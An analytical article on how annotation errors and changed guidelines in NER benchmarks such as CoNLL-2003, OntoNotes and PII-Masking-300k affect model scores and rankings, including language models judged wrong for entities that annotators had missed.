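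The gains were spread over all subjects. LUKE's score rose from 95.93 to 98.29 on sport, from 94.72 to 97.54 on world events and from 89.22 to 92.67 on the economy. Economic reports are still the hardest because they are full of abbreviations such as "NYMEX", obscure companies and capitalised words that are not names. LUKE's recall is now 99.22% on names that also appear in the training data and 94.64% on names that do not. Models therefore mainly need to improve at recognising unfamiliar names, a weakness that the label errors had made harder to see.

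Rücker and Akbik instead retrained four models on CleanCoNLL, and the best reached 97.08. FLERT gained 3.0 points, compared with 2.3 when Rueda and colleagues changed only its test set. The two test sets have different labels, so the 0.7-point difference can't be attributed to cleaner training data alone.

### Did the rankings change?

Re-annotation hardly changed the models' ranking. Their order is the same on the original labels as in the 2019 review, CoNLL++, ReCoNLL and CoNLL#. On CleanCoNLL the top two swap places, but they were only 0.1 points apart both before and after.

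Reiss and colleagues' results show small changes in the ranking of the 2003 entries, although they reported that it did not change. The fifth and sixth entries swap places and the eighth drops to tenth. In each case, the overtaken entry had originally led by less than half a point.

Some gaps between models widened after re-annotation. LUKE's lead over FLERT grew from 0.8 points on the original labels to 1.1 on CoNLL#. Flair trailed FLERT by 1.2 points on the original labels and by 2.8 on CleanCoNLL. Wang and colleagues took a similar result as a sign that their test set, CoNLL++, separates models better. Two of their older taggers, LSTM-CRF and LSTM-CNNs-CRF, tied at 90.6 on the original labels and scored 91.5 and 91.9 on CoNLL++. This 0.4-point gap is weak evidence, because the second tagger's score varied by about half a point between training runs.

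These comparisons are a weak test of whether label errors can put the wrong model first. Nearly all the models had probably learned the same annotators' habits from the CoNLL-2003 training labels, so corrections would affect their scores similarly. Corrections are more likely to reverse the ranking of models that learned the task in different ways, such as a tagger trained on the benchmark and a language model given only instructions.

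### How many model errors were label errors?

For each version of the corpus, Rücker and Akbik took a FLERT model trained on it, drew 100 of its errors at random and had two expert annotators judge each one independently. The annotators could decide that the model was wrong, that the label was wrong, or that both answers were defensible. On the original corpus, 47% of the sampled errors were correct predictions counted as errors because the label was wrong. The share was 31% on the Reiss version and 6% or 7% on CleanCoNLL, depending on how the corpus treats adjectives such as "Italian".

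The 47% figure fits the scores fairly well. FLERT scored 93.94 on the original labels, about 6.1 points short of perfect. If 47% of its errors were actually correct predictions, the shortfall would be about 3.2 points and the score about 96.8. FLERT scored 96.98 on CleanCoNLL. This comparison is rough because the CleanCoNLL score comes from a retrained model, but the two results could easily have disagreed.

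The exact percentages are uncertain because the sample was only 100. The true share could be anywhere from about 37% to 57% for the original corpus and from about 3% to 13% for CleanCoNLL. The drop between them is far too large to be chance. The drop from 47% to 31% probably isn't chance either, but the sample is too small to estimate its size precisely.

A more serious problem is that the judges, Rücker and Akbik, had written the CleanCoNLL labels themselves. They concede that this was not ideal and say they lacked time. Even scrupulous judges tend to agree with their own earlier decisions. Someone who thought that "England" in a football report should be a location would find fewer errors in the original labels and many more in CleanCoNLL. The review therefore measures how well each version follows Rücker and Akbik's reading of the rules. That is still worth knowing, because a benchmark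 with consistent rules is useful even to people who would have chosen different ones.

The review also covered only disagreements between FLERT and the labels, so it would have missed any label error that the model had learned to repeat.

The same two people also relabelled, without a model, 100 sentences on which at least two versions of the corpus differed. About 10% of the mentions were wrong or missing in the original corpus, about 7% in the Reiss version and about 1% in CleanCoNLL. These are not error rates for the whole corpus, because the sample included only sentences whose labels somebody had already changed. The check could not find errors in sentences that all the versions label alike.

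### The corrected versions disagree with one another

A football headline in the test set reads "SOCCER - JAPAN GET LUCKY WIN, CHINA IN SURPRISE DEFEAT". The original labels mark Japan as a location and China as a person. CoNLL++ labels both teams as locations, as the MUC rules require, while CleanCoNLL, Rücker and Akbik's release, labels both as organisations. A model that answers "location" twice gets one name right on the original labels, two on CoNLL++ and none on CleanCoNLL.

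Rueda and colleagues counted how many token labels differ between each pair of versions of the test set.

| | Original | CoNLL++ | ReCoNLL | Reiss version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL++ | 309 | | | |
| ReCoNLL | 105 | 276 | | |
| Reiss version | 565 | 544 | 599 | |
| CoNLL# | 457 | 261 | 360 | 494 |

The corrected versions don't all fix the same errors. If they did, they would be much closer to one another than to the original, but the Reiss version differs from ReCoNLL on 599 tokens and from the uncorrected test set on only 565. The changes that Fu and colleagues made in ReCoNLL therefore moved its labels further from the Reiss version. ReCoNLL and CoNLL++ overlap somewhat, but the counts imply that at most 69 of the 105 changes in ReCoNLL are also in CoNLL++.

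Where CoNLL++ and ReCoNLL disagreed, the adjudicator for CoNLL# chose the CoNLL++ label in 69% of cases and the ReCoNLL label in 27%. In 10 cases neither was right. In disagreements involving the Reiss version, the adjudicator chose its label less than 5% of the time. This low rate overstates the number of mistakes Reiss and colleagues made, because the adjudicator applied the original annotation rules, some of which they had changed.

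Rueda and colleagues also compared the three most thorough versions with one another, token by token.

| Version that stands alone | Tokens |
|---|---|
| CleanCoNLL | 316 |
| CoNLL# | 291 |
| Reiss version | 180 |
| All three differ | 15 |

The three versions agree on the other 49,593 tokens, or 98.4%, but most tokens are not part of a name and nobody disputes them. The 802 disputed tokens outnumber the 457 that Rueda and colleagues had corrected. The Reiss version is least often the one that differs from the other two, as expected, since Rücker and Akbik built on it.

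CleanCoNLL and CoNLL# differ on 622 tokens. Even if each disputed name covers two tokens, that is about 300 of the 5,600 or so names in the test set. A model that reproduced CleanCoNLL perfectly would then lose around five points on CoNLL# and score below LUKE. The two scores of about 97% measure agreement with noticeably different sets of labels, so they don't confirm each other.

The corrections are still useful, since all the versions remove plain mistakes such as China labeled as a person. But an F1 on "corrected CoNLL-2003" can't be interpreted without the name of the version, and a one-point gap between scores from different versions means nothing.

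### Which labels researchers use now

The scores above are from 2024 or earlier. More recent work still uses the original labels as well as the corrected ones.

In 2026, Zhan and colleagues scored their fine-tuned open models on the original test set. The best of them, Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters, scored 93.85, and the best older tagger on their list scored 93.64. They concluded that the language model had surpassed the older systems, but they ran each model only once, and Rücker and Akbik found that FLERT's score on these labels varied by about 0.3 points between runs. The 0.2-point lead is smaller than that variation, and much smaller than the two or three points by which label errors seem to lower scores. Scores on the original labels have also barely moved since 2019, when Pooled Flair scored 93.14. Either named-entity recognition has not improved in seven years, despite large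 advances in the rest of the field, or the original test set can no longer be used to measure its progress.

Other researchers now treat the corrected labels as the truth. For example, *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (2026) compares training methods meant to cope with faulty labels. On a cleaned subset of CoNLL-2003, the language model XLM-RoBERTa scored at best 94.8 after training on clean labels and 90.2 after training on the original annotators' labels. Merdjanovska and colleagues found a gap of about the same size in 2024, so newer training methods have not made up for the errors.

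Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*, used CleanCoNLL as the answer key to test how many labels an auditor must check to estimate an error rate. By that key, 1.20% of the original corpus's 301,353 tokens have the wrong label. Rücker and Akbik describe the same corrections as 7.0% of labels. The token percentage is lower only because its denominator includes the ordinary words between the names.

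### Is CoNLL-2003 unusual?

CoNLL-2003 has had far more scrutiny than any other entity benchmark, so its reputation for errors could be undeserved. OntoNotes 5.0, the largest English corpus with entity labels, is the best comparison. It has about two million tokens of news, broadcasts, web text and telephone conversations, labelled with 18 entity types, including dates and sums of money. Its makers reported that annotators labelled the names in a single pass.

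Bernier-Colborne and Vajjala (2024), in *Annotation Errors and NER*, looked for errors in all three parts of the corpus with three simple techniques that don't need a trained model. They read every mention of four rare types (languages, laws, events and products). They also listed mentions that contained a surprising word, meaning one that was absent from the training data, usually appears outside names, or usually belongs to a different type. This list held more than 20,000 different mentions from the training set alone. Finally, they read through the most frequent pairs of name and type, where an entry such as "first" with the type PERSON stands out.

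Many of the errors followed a pattern, so the re-annotators wrote a script that proposed the same correction wherever the pattern occurred, for a person to confirm. For example, under the guidelines "the" is not part of a name, yet annotators had often included it in "the US" and "the White House". Going through several thousand mentions that began with "the" or "a" took about an hour.

In OntoNotes, Bernier-Colborne and Vajjala corrected the boundaries or type of about 8% of mentions, in roughly 10% of the sentences. That is close to the 7.0% in CleanCoNLL, but about three-quarters of the CleanCoNLL changes are to the type. Of the 892 mentions altered in the OntoNotes test set, 820 needed only new boundaries, mostly to remove an article, a possessive ending or a stray punctuation mark. In the training set, they changed the type of less than 1% of mentions. Few readers would mind whether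 a system returns "the White House" or "White House", but strict F1 counts the difference as two errors.

Some of the mistakes were much stranger. "Interesting" in "Russia is also very interesting" had the label for a country or city, and so did the phrase "the fleas are gone". Many of these errors came from transcripts of telephone calls, where the labels had slipped out of line with the words, rather than from annotators. The training set has at least four or five such stretches, one of them more than 5,000 lines long. Anyone who read a single page would have noticed the errors, which suggests that very few people read these transcripts for years.

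Bernier-Colborne and Vajjala then trained three widely used entity-recognition programs on the old labels and on the new ones. They saved both the best and the last version of the spaCy model.

| Model | F1 on original labels | F1 on corrected labels |
|---|---|---|
| spaCy, best | 89.70 | 90.97 |
| spaCy, last | 89.51 | 90.54 |
| Stanza | 85.92 | 87.52 |
| Flair | 89.58 | 90.59 |

The average gain is 1.2 points. The re-annotation changed both the training and test labels, so the results show that the corrected labels are easier to learn, as expected once "the" is consistently left out. They do not show how many errors of published models were label errors, because no model trained on the old labels was tested on the new ones.

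Results for single types varied much more. Scores for works of art rose by 11 to 18 points, while scores for sums of money fell by 2 to 4 points in all four models. For events, both spaCy models got worse (by 4.8 and 7.7 points) and the other two improved. Bernier-Colborne and Vajjala suspect that ambiguous guidelines caused the falls, and they left ambiguous labels unchanged. Their corrections may also have contributed. They extended some money mentions to include the currency and changed others to plain numbers, so if they missed some cases, the labels would be less consistent than before. They acknowledge that they may have introduced some errors.

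Rueda and colleagues report that the Dutch, German and Spanish corpora from the same series of competitions also have systematic errors. In the Spanish test set, many mentions include the quotation marks around the name.

So CoNLL-2003 does not look unusual, though OntoNotes could still have more errors than these figures suggest. All three techniques start from mentions that annotators had already marked, so they could hardly find a name that had no label. Bernier-Colborne and Vajjala did add some unlabeled names, including "Putin" and "Iraq", that they happened to notice while correcting something else. They added 353 to the training set, which originally had 81,828 mentions, and three to the test set.

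## Language models marked wrong for entities the annotators missed

The re-annotation studies mostly tested taggers trained on the benchmark's own labels. A language model that works from written instructions has not learned the annotators' habits from those labels, unless it saw the benchmark during pretraining. It is therefore more likely than those taggers to mark a name the annotators missed, which is then scored as a false positive.

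Researchers have suspected since 2023 that many of these false positives are correct answers, and a few have checked. Their results vary widely. In one test, nearly half of a model's apparent false positives were entities the annotators had missed, but in another test of the same model, the share was about 2%.

### Early counts for ChatGPT and GPT-4

*Is Information Extraction Solved by ChatGPT?* (2023) tested ChatGPT on the sentences of the CoNLL-2003 test set. The prompts listed the four entity types, and ChatGPT had to find every name that fitted one of them. Across five wordings of the prompt, all without examples, its F1 averaged 60.1, while the best trained tagger cited in the paper scored 94.6.

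They then sorted the errors by type. The largest group, 6,361 of 19,348 errors (32.9%), was what they called unannotated spans, pieces of a sentence that ChatGPT returned as entities but that have no gold label. They wrote that this raised concerns about the quality of the labels.

The count is weak evidence for that. Spans are in this group only because they had no label, so the group mixes names the annotators missed with ordinary words that ChatGPT mistook for names. The researchers did not count the two separately.

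Later corrections of the corpus suggest that names the annotators missed account for only a minority of ChatGPT's extra spans. The total of 19,348 errors is more than three times the number of mentions in the test set, so it presumably covers all five wordings, which makes about 1,270 unannotated spans for each. In CoNLL#, Rueda and colleagues changed only 457 token labels in the whole test set, for errors of every kind. Even if every change had added a missing name, about two-thirds of ChatGPT's extra spans would still be wrong, and many of the changes did something else, such as correcting a type.

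Han, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study on Information Extraction using Large Language Models*, updated the work with GPT-4, which scored 72.3 without examples. On a sample of 2,000 test sentences they counted 1,948 errors, of which 227 (11.65%) were unannotated spans. That is roughly one for every nine sentences, where ChatGPT had produced more than one for every three. The gold labels were the same both times, so the drop must come from a better model and a better prompt. Most of ChatGPT's extra spans were therefore probably its own mistakes. (The two percentages are not quite comparable, because the 2024 count enters most type errors twice, once as a missing type and once as an incorrect one.)

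The share was much higher in the three other tasks that Han, Yang and colleagues examined, at 34% for relations between entities, 39% for words that signal an event, and 48% for the features that reviewers praise or criticise. They see this as a further reason to doubt the labels. It may also mean people find it harder to agree on what signals an event than on what is a name. *Evaluating ChatGPT's Information Extraction Capabilities* (2023) reports that ChatGPT did badly when it had to choose from a fixed list of labels but gave reasonable answers without one.

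None of these studies shows how many of the extra answers were right, because someone who knows the annotation rules would have to read each case. Two groups published reviews in 2026 that came closer to doing this.

### The Privacy Filter audit

In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a small model that finds personal information in text so that other software can mask it. OpenAI trained it as a language model and then converted it into a tagger, which gives each token one of eight types or none. The types include private person, private address, account number and secret (a password or access key). Its task is named-entity recognition with an unusual list of types.

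OpenAI (2026) tested the model on the held-out part of PII-Masking-300k, a large benchmark of synthetic texts in six languages. The benchmark has more than thirty types of personally identifiable information (PII), such as first name, passport number and street, so OpenAI mapped these onto the model's eight types and dropped any with no counterpart.

When OpenAI's staff read the apparent errors, they found many identifiers that the model had marked correctly but the benchmark had left unlabelled. They also found many labels on text that was not personal information. They set out to correct both problems in two stages.

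The first stage used fixed rules. A program looked for examples that labelled the same string as two different types, and resolved the clear cases by pattern, such as the form of an email address, or by context, such as the words around a phone number. It also removed labels from placeholders like "Unknown" and "no disponible" (Spanish for "not available").

Rules like these cannot find a name that has no label, so the second stage used GPT-5.4, an OpenAI reasoning model. For each string that Privacy Filter had detected but the benchmark had not labelled, GPT-5.4 read the whole example and decided either that a label was missing or that it could not tell. It judged labels to be missing for about 10,000 strings in 8,000 examples, roughly one test example in six. OpenAI left these strings out of the corrected scores. De Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026) describe the same procedure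 in the August edition of the model card.

OpenAI also applied it to CredData, a collection of program code in which people have marked real passwords and keys. The table gives the results for both benchmarks. Span F1 counts whole identifiers, and the other columns count tokens.

| Benchmark and labels | Precision | Recall | F1 | Span F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PII-Masking-300k, baseline | 0.940 | 0.980 | 0.960 | 0.926 |
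| PII-Masking-300k, corrected | 0.968 | 0.981 | 0.974 | 0.942 |
| CredData, baseline | 0.747 | 0.965 | 0.842 | 0.617 |
| CredData, corrected | 0.750 | 0.965 | 0.844 | 0.624 |

The word "baseline" is misleading, because OpenAI computed those scores after the rules had repaired the labels. (The sentence introducing the results describes the baseline datasets "as provided", which contradicts the account of the method.) The 1.4-point rise in F1 therefore measures only the second stage. The rules may have raised F1 further, but the model card gives no score on the original labels.

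### Why precision rose and recall did not

Of every 1,000 tokens that Privacy Filter marked as personal information in PII-Masking-300k, about 940 matched the baseline labels and 60 did not. The corrected precision implies that about 31 of the 60 still counted as errors after the review, so GPT-5.4 judged that nearly half of these false positives belonged to real identifiers.

Leaving those tokens out raises precision by almost three points. Recall does not depend on false positives, so it stays where it was.

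Recall rises slightly in the published figures, from 98.04% to 98.08%, and OpenAI does not explain why. If OpenAI had added the missing labels to the gold file and counted the model's answers as correct, recall would have risen by about that much, because each new match adds to both the numerator and the denominator. Whether it did so changes this model's F1 by no more than a tenth of a point.

The choice of what to review matters more. GPT-5.4 examined only strings that Privacy Filter had found. If the annotators and Privacy Filter both missed a name, it was never reviewed, so it never became a false negative. This procedure can raise a model's score but not lower it.

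OpenAI also asked a reasoning model to review labeled strings that Privacy Filter had not detected. Some of these labels were spurious, and removing them would have raised recall. But people who checked the model's decisions agreed with only 85% of them, so OpenAI kept all of these labels. This cautious choice lowered Privacy Filter's measured recall by at most two points, since recall was already 98%.

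The check on the missing labels went much better. People reviewed 100 of the decisions and agreed with every one. With a sample that small, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, or some 300 of the 10,000 strings, but that would change precision by only about a tenth of a point.

A better reason for doubt is that the reviewers may not have been independent. The people marked whether they agreed with GPT-5.4's decision, so they presumably knew what it was, and it is easier to accept a reasonable answer than to reach it alone. GPT-5.4 was not a neutral judge of Privacy Filter either, because OpenAI had used a model from the same GPT-5 family to label public training data that lacked labels. Privacy Filter may therefore have learned what counts as personal information partly from a model closely related to its reviewer. Some of the 10,000 strings could be cases where the two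 models agree and the makers of the benchmark would disagree with both.

CredData offers some reassurance on this point, because the same procedure barely changed the scores there. Precision rose from 0.747 to 0.750, and GPT-5.4 excused only about 2% of the false-positive tokens. A reviewer that always sided with Privacy Filter would have excused far more. CredData had sorted suspicious strings into real credentials, false alarms and unclear cases, which probably left few real credentials unlabeled. Most of the model's false positives on CredData were therefore real errors, and a quarter of the tokens it marked as secrets were wrong even after correction.

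### What the corrected score is worth

OpenAI's announcement describes Privacy Filter as state of the art on PII-Masking-300k once the benchmark's annotation problems are corrected. The announcement gives no corrected scores for other systems, so readers cannot check the comparison. A fair comparison would also be hard to make because the list of missing labels contains only names that Privacy Filter found. Another system that found different unlabelled names would still lose precision for them.

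*A Comparative Study of Light-weight Language Models for PII Masking* (2025) audits the English part of PII-Masking-200k, a sister dataset, and gives independent evidence that data of this kind has faults. Simple patterns for emails, phone numbers and the like turned up 1,150 failures among 385,284 masked items, most often for email addresses. The audit also found 225 different tags, some of them duplicates (TEL and TEL_B) and others meaningless (XXXX and EOF). The failures are only 0.3% of the items, but patterns can find only identifiers with a regular form, so they would miss an unlabelled personal name.

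Label errors do not account for every difference between published scores. Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, tested the model on 2,000 examples from AI4Privacy, the publisher of PII-Masking-300k, and counted a prediction as correct only if its boundaries matched exactly. The model had a precision of 0.862 and a recall of 0.849. Its F1 was 0.855, seven points below OpenAI's baseline span F1. Uppala does not mention correcting any labels.

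Unlabelled entities cannot explain such a gap, because recall is as low as precision. One possible cause is that the benchmark has separate types for first names and surnames, so a model that returns "Maya Chen" as one person could be marked wrong unless the evaluator joins the two labels first. Uppala's F1 scores of 0.969 for email addresses and 0.777 for people fit this explanation but do not prove it.

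By contrast, OpenAI's own breakdown by language shows precision 4.5 to 8 points lower than recall in all six languages. That fits the review's finding of many missing labels, though the scores alone could not have proved it.

### Hospital notes that lowered a score

Correcting the labels could only raise the model's score in the Privacy Filter audit. But in a study at Texas Children's Hospital in Houston, correction lowered a score sharply, because the researchers added the missing labels to the gold file and then scored systems that had not found those entities.

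In *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI*, Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026) studied how well language models remove identifying details from medical notes so that researchers can use the notes. "PHI" is protected health information, the term in HIPAA, the US health privacy law. One HIPAA standard lists 18 kinds of identifier to remove, such as names, dates and record numbers. The last is a catch-all for any other unique identifier, which matters because a note can identify a patient without a name. In children's cancer care, a particular clinic, a rare diagnosis and a date may together fit only one child.

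The study used 100 notes from the hospital's cancer service, in which three clinical annotators marked 5,322 identifiers. A paediatric oncologist had trained them to mark both standard identifiers and those specific to the hospital. They settled doubtful cases by discussion instead of labelling the notes twice independently, so there is no figure for inter-annotator agreement.

The researchers asked eight language models to replace the identifiers in each note with placeholders such as "[NAME]" and leave the rest unchanged. A gold label counted as found if its text no longer appeared in the output, and a placeholder that matched no label counted as a false positive. The placeholder's type did not matter, so replacing a date with "[NAME]" still counted as a success. The researchers treated recall as the most important measure because a missed identifier exposes a patient, while an unnecessary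 placeholder only makes the note less useful.

Each model was tested with three prompts. The Baseline prompt listed the 18 kinds of identifier. The Targeted prompt added four kinds that models had often missed: staff names next to their qualifications, pager numbers, the hospital's names and abbreviations, and the names of its buildings. The Precision prompt kept all of this and added examples of text to leave alone, such as clock times, laboratory values and drug doses.

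On the original labels, the strongest model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored highest with the simplest prompt. Its F1 was 0.918 with the Baseline prompt, 0.893 with the Precision prompt and about 0.88 with the Targeted prompt. The longer prompts found a few more identifiers but produced many more false positives.

The researchers noticed a pattern in those false positives while testing pipelines in which one model redacts a note and another checks the result. The models kept removing the same unlabelled terms, including "TCH" for the hospital itself, codes for its operating rooms such as "CC OR", and the name of a building, Mark Wallace Tower. Across the 100 notes, the researchers counted 414 such identifiers with no gold label. The annotators had been instructed to mark such terms, so these look like omissions rather than a disagreement over the rules. The annotators may have missed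 them because people who work in a hospital can stop noticing its abbreviations.

To test this, the team picked the ten notes where the models and the labels disagreed most. An expert judged 49 of the unlabelled terms in context and found that all were real identifiers. They were instances of 22 different terms, which the team then labelled wherever they occurred in the ten notes. This added 227 labels to the existing 1,531, an increase of 15%. Of the new labels, 209 were for places.

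### Why the Baseline prompt fell

On the ten notes, Sonnet 4.6 using the Baseline prompt had a recall of 0.972 with the original labels and 0.847 with the added labels, although the model's behaviour had not changed.

Recall fell because, with the Baseline prompt, the model had left practically all of the 227 added identifiers in the text. Its recall of 0.972 on the original 1,531 labels means that it removed about 1,488 of them. If it had removed none of the new ones, its recall would be 1,488 / 1,758, or 0.846, almost exactly the reported figure. With the Precision prompt, it removed 222 of the 227.

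| Prompt | Original labels found (of 1,531) | Added labels found (of 227) | Recall before | Recall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | about 1,488 | almost none | 0.972 | 0.847 |
| Precision | about 1,503 | 222 | about 0.98 | 0.981 |

With the Baseline prompt, the model had benefited from missing the same entities as the annotators, as model D did in the earlier worked example. Both missed them because the prompt listed general categories and the annotators had mostly marked general categories. Once the team added the missing labels, the model's omissions counted as false negatives.

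With the Precision prompt, each added label that matched one of the model's predictions turned a false positive into a true positive, which raised precision and left recall about the same.

The ranking of the prompts changed as a result. On the corrected notes, the Precision prompt had an F1 of 0.907 and the Targeted prompt 0.887, and Palacios and colleagues report that the Baseline prompt, previously the best, fell behind. With a recall of 0.847, it would have needed a precision of nearly 0.98 to match the Precision prompt's F1, and its precision on the full set of notes was 0.88. The original ranking used 100 notes and the corrected one used ten, so the change is not purely an effect of the labels. But the drop in recall was measured on identical notes, so it is purely an effect of the labels, and it is large enough to account for the reversal.

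A hospital that had trusted the original scores would have chosen the prompt that leaves its own name in the records.

### How far the hospital result reaches

Palacios and colleagues state three biases in the corrected labels. They chose the ten notes for having the most disagreements, so these notes contain more of the hospital's own identifiers than usual. They added labels only for the 22 terms that the models had found, so other omissions remain. Because those terms came from the models' output, the correction also partly favors the models when they are scored. They therefore use the corrected labels only to compare systems on those ten notes, not to estimate how well any system would do on the whole collection.

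The researchers also acknowledge that they wrote the Targeted and Precision prompts after studying the Baseline errors in the same 100 notes. The longer prompts name "TCH", for example. Their advantage would probably be smaller on notes the researchers had not seen, and another hospital would need its own list of such terms.

The expert's verdict is strong for the terms it covers, but the 49 cases are not a random sample of the 414 candidates. They all came from the notes with the most disagreements, and they cover only 22 distinct terms. The other candidates could include more mistakes by the models. According to the paper, one of its authors judged the identifiers, which is common in such work but makes the verdict less independent.

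The paper's figures don't fully support its conclusion that what looked like over-redaction was largely identifiers the annotators had missed. With the Precision prompt, Sonnet 4.6's precision and recall on the 100 notes imply about 1,060 false positives. Even if all 414 candidates were real identifiers and the model had found every one, they would make up less than 40% of these. Other models produced many more false positives. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, produced 3,251 with the Baseline prompt, and many of those must have been ordinary medical text. Telling it what to leave unredacted raised its precision from 0.613 to 0.816.

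The true share could be higher than these counts suggest, since the search for omissions was incomplete. After correction, the Precision prompt still produced 310 to 329 false positives per run on the ten notes. The researchers looked at a sample and thought many were also entities the annotators had missed, such as the dates of follow-up appointments, but they did not check them systematically.

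### Careless annotators or a careless model

A smaller review from biomedicine found a lower share of missing labels. *Better Generalizing to Unseen Concepts* (2026) used a language model to tag passages with biomedical concepts, a task close to entity recognition. All 104 of the model's apparent false positives in 20 random passages were checked by hand. Of these, 18 (17.3%) were concepts that the passage supported but the annotators had missed. The rest were the model's errors, most often stretching a partial clue into a broader claim (29.8% of the 104) or inferring something the passage did not state (26.9%). With a sample this small, the true share of missing labels could be from about 10% to 25%.

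The share of false positives that turn out to be real entities depends on the model as well as the labels, so it doesn't show that these labels are better than those in PII-Masking-300k, where the share was nearly half. Suppose annotators missed 40 entities and two models both find all 40. If one model also wrongly tags 10 other strings as entities, 80% of its apparent false positives are real entities. If the other wrongly tags 200, the figure is 17%, even though the labels are the same.

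Comparing the number of missing labels with the number of existing ones is a better way to judge the annotators. The table gives both measures, calculated from the published figures. Its first two rows count tokens, and the others count whole identifiers or concepts.

| Test | Real entities among apparent false positives | Missing labels per 100 existing labels |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy Filter on PII-Masking-300k | 48% | 3 |
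| Privacy Filter on CredData | 2% | 0.5 |
| Sonnet 4.6, Precision prompt, ten hospital notes | about 41% | 15 |
| Biomedical concepts, 20 passages | 17% | 49 |

By the second measure, the biomedical labels are by far the least complete. The annotators marked 37 concepts in the 20 passages and missed at least 18. The first measure doesn't show this because the model also made many mistakes of its own. The labels in PII-Masking-300k are fairly complete, and the omissions stand out only because Privacy Filter makes so few other errors. The hospital figure is high partly because the researchers chose the notes with the most disagreements.

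The figures in the last column are minimums, since each review covered only names that a model had found. They also depend on reviewers having asked whether the benchmark's own rules call for a label, not just whether the name is a real entity. *ToMMeR* (2025), which presents a mention detector built on a large language model, illustrates the difference. Its developers had a language model judge the detected mentions that lacked a label in two benchmarks, MultiNERD and the biomedical corpus GENIA. Five computer scientists then judged samples of these mentions without seeing the model's verdicts, and agreed with it on 91.5% of 1,200 mentions from MultiNERD and 78.5% of 600 from GENIA. The developers concluded that most of the mentions without a label were real entities outside the scope of the annotation. If so, the annotators had followed their instructions, and the missing labels were not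 errors.

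## When the model and the guidelines read a text differently

A missing label, or a type or boundary that looks wrong, is an error only if it breaks the annotation guidelines. So when a model's answer seems reasonable but differs from the gold label, there are three possible explanations. The annotators may have broken the guidelines, which is a label error. They may have followed a rule that the model did not have or did not apply, in which case the label is correct. Or the text may support both answers, but the gold file has room only for the one the annotators chose.

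Fixing a label error makes a benchmark a better test of the same task, but changing a label that follows the annotation guidelines makes it a test of a different task. Scores may then change for reasons unrelated to mistakes by the annotators or the model.

### Names that the rules settle

National teams are the clearest example. The annotators labelled Japan LOC in football reports, as the MUC rules require. A model that answers ORG is therefore scored as wrong on the original labels but right on the Reiss version and CleanCoNLL, whose makers changed the rule.

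Under the same MUC rules, a local team called by a place name is an organisation. The original file mistakenly labels the Australian sides Tasmania and Victoria as LOC too. Rueda and colleagues corrected those labels and left Japan's unchanged. An auditor without a copy of the rules would see LOC labels on sports teams and treat them all alike. Rueda and colleagues kept the old rule, though they accept that if every team were labelled ORG, models would not have to make an arbitrary distinction.

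The corpus leaves "East Coast" unlabelled because the MUC rules exclude regions within a country that are named only by a compass direction, and the annotators applied this rule consistently. All three models that Rueda and colleagues tested labelled such regions as locations, probably because of the capital letters. Two of the models twice returned "Canadian West Coast" as a single location where the gold file seems to have only "Canadian", as MISC, so each time the mistake counted as both a false positive for the longer span and a false negative for "Canadian". Most readers would probably agree with the models' labels, since the West Coast is a named place, but the gold labels are correct under the MUC rules.

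In an oil market report, the gold label for "Permian" in "Permian cash prices" is MISC, because CoNLL-2003 puts adjectives formed from names in that class. Zhan and colleagues' fine-tuned Llama 3.1 model labeled it LOC, and they suggest that the model had learned in pretraining to associate the word with a region. Oil traders do use "Permian" for the Permian Basin in Texas and New Mexico, so the model's label is geographically correct even though it is an error under the guidelines.

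Corrected labels can sometimes look odd. *Different Tastes of Entities* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) points out that CleanCoNLL labels "Atlanta" in "the flight to Atlanta" as an organisation. Rücker and Akbik classed public facilities as organisations to make types depend less on context, and the city's name here presumably stands for its airport. A model that labels it LOC gives the answer most people would give, but that answer is scored as wrong. I would not call CleanCoNLL's label an error, since it follows the dataset's guidelines, though the rule on facilities is open to criticism.

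### How many disagreements are errors?

Peng and colleagues tried to count how often each of the three explanations applied. They drew 200 entities from the CoNLL-2003 test set on which the original labels and CleanCoNLL differ, and a computational linguist sorted the differences by cause. They did the same for two published versions of a Danish corpus, and for a new Bavarian corpus that two people had labelled independently.

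| Corpus | Disagreements sorted | Different guidelines | Annotator error | Ambiguous text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 200 | 80.0% | 10.5% | 9.5% |
| Danish | 118 | 52.5% | 41.5% | 6.0% |
| Bavarian | 64 | 17.2% | 67.2% | 15.6% |

The Bavarian annotators worked from the same guidelines and nobody had yet reconciled their labels, so most of their disagreements were slips or gaps in knowledge, such as not recognising Feucht as a small town. The English corpus is the opposite case because several teams had already corrected it, and the latest had also changed the guidelines.

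The categories are not clear-cut. When two people sorted the same 50 English cases, their agreement was 0.62 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The hardest choice was whether the text lacked information or the annotator lacked knowledge. The sorting also depends on how thorough the guidelines are. The Bavarian annotators disagreed about whether the supermarket chain Edeka is a location or an organisation when someone is going there. This counted as an annotator error because the Bavarian guidelines cover the case, but Peng and colleagues say that in English it would have counted as a difference in guidelines.

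The 10.5% for English is probably too low. CleanCoNLL changed 9.4% of the test labels, or about 530, and 10.5% of those would be about 55 plain errors. But the cautious 2019 review found 99, even though it left out MISC. One likely reason is that a label can break the old rules and also differ from the new ones. For example, changing Tasmania from LOC to ORG fits CleanCoNLL's new rule for teams, so it could be mistaken for a guideline change, although the old label was wrong under the old rules too. Differences in the rules still seem to account for most of the changes, but for fewer than four in five.

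Peng and colleagues also asked 27 students of computational linguistics to label difficult names, after a seven-minute introduction and a walk through the CoNLL-2003 guidelines. They kept the 14 students whose answers matched any one published version of the labels at least 80% of the time. Here are six of the names, in square brackets.

| Text | Original label | CleanCoNLL | Students' votes |
|---|---|---|---|
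| "LA CLIPPERS AT [NEW YORK]" | LOC | ORG | 14 LOC |
| "[White House] spokesman" | LOC | ORG | 11 ORG, 2 LOC, 1 MISC |
| "the man who kicked [Australia] to defeat" | LOC | ORG | 9 ORG, 5 LOC |
| "UK bookmakers [William Hill]" | PER | ORG | 9 ORG, 5 PER |
| "there is no [God]" | PER | MISC | 10 PER, 4 MISC |
| "Italy's [Fascist] dictator" | none | MISC | 8 none, 3 ORG, 3 MISC |

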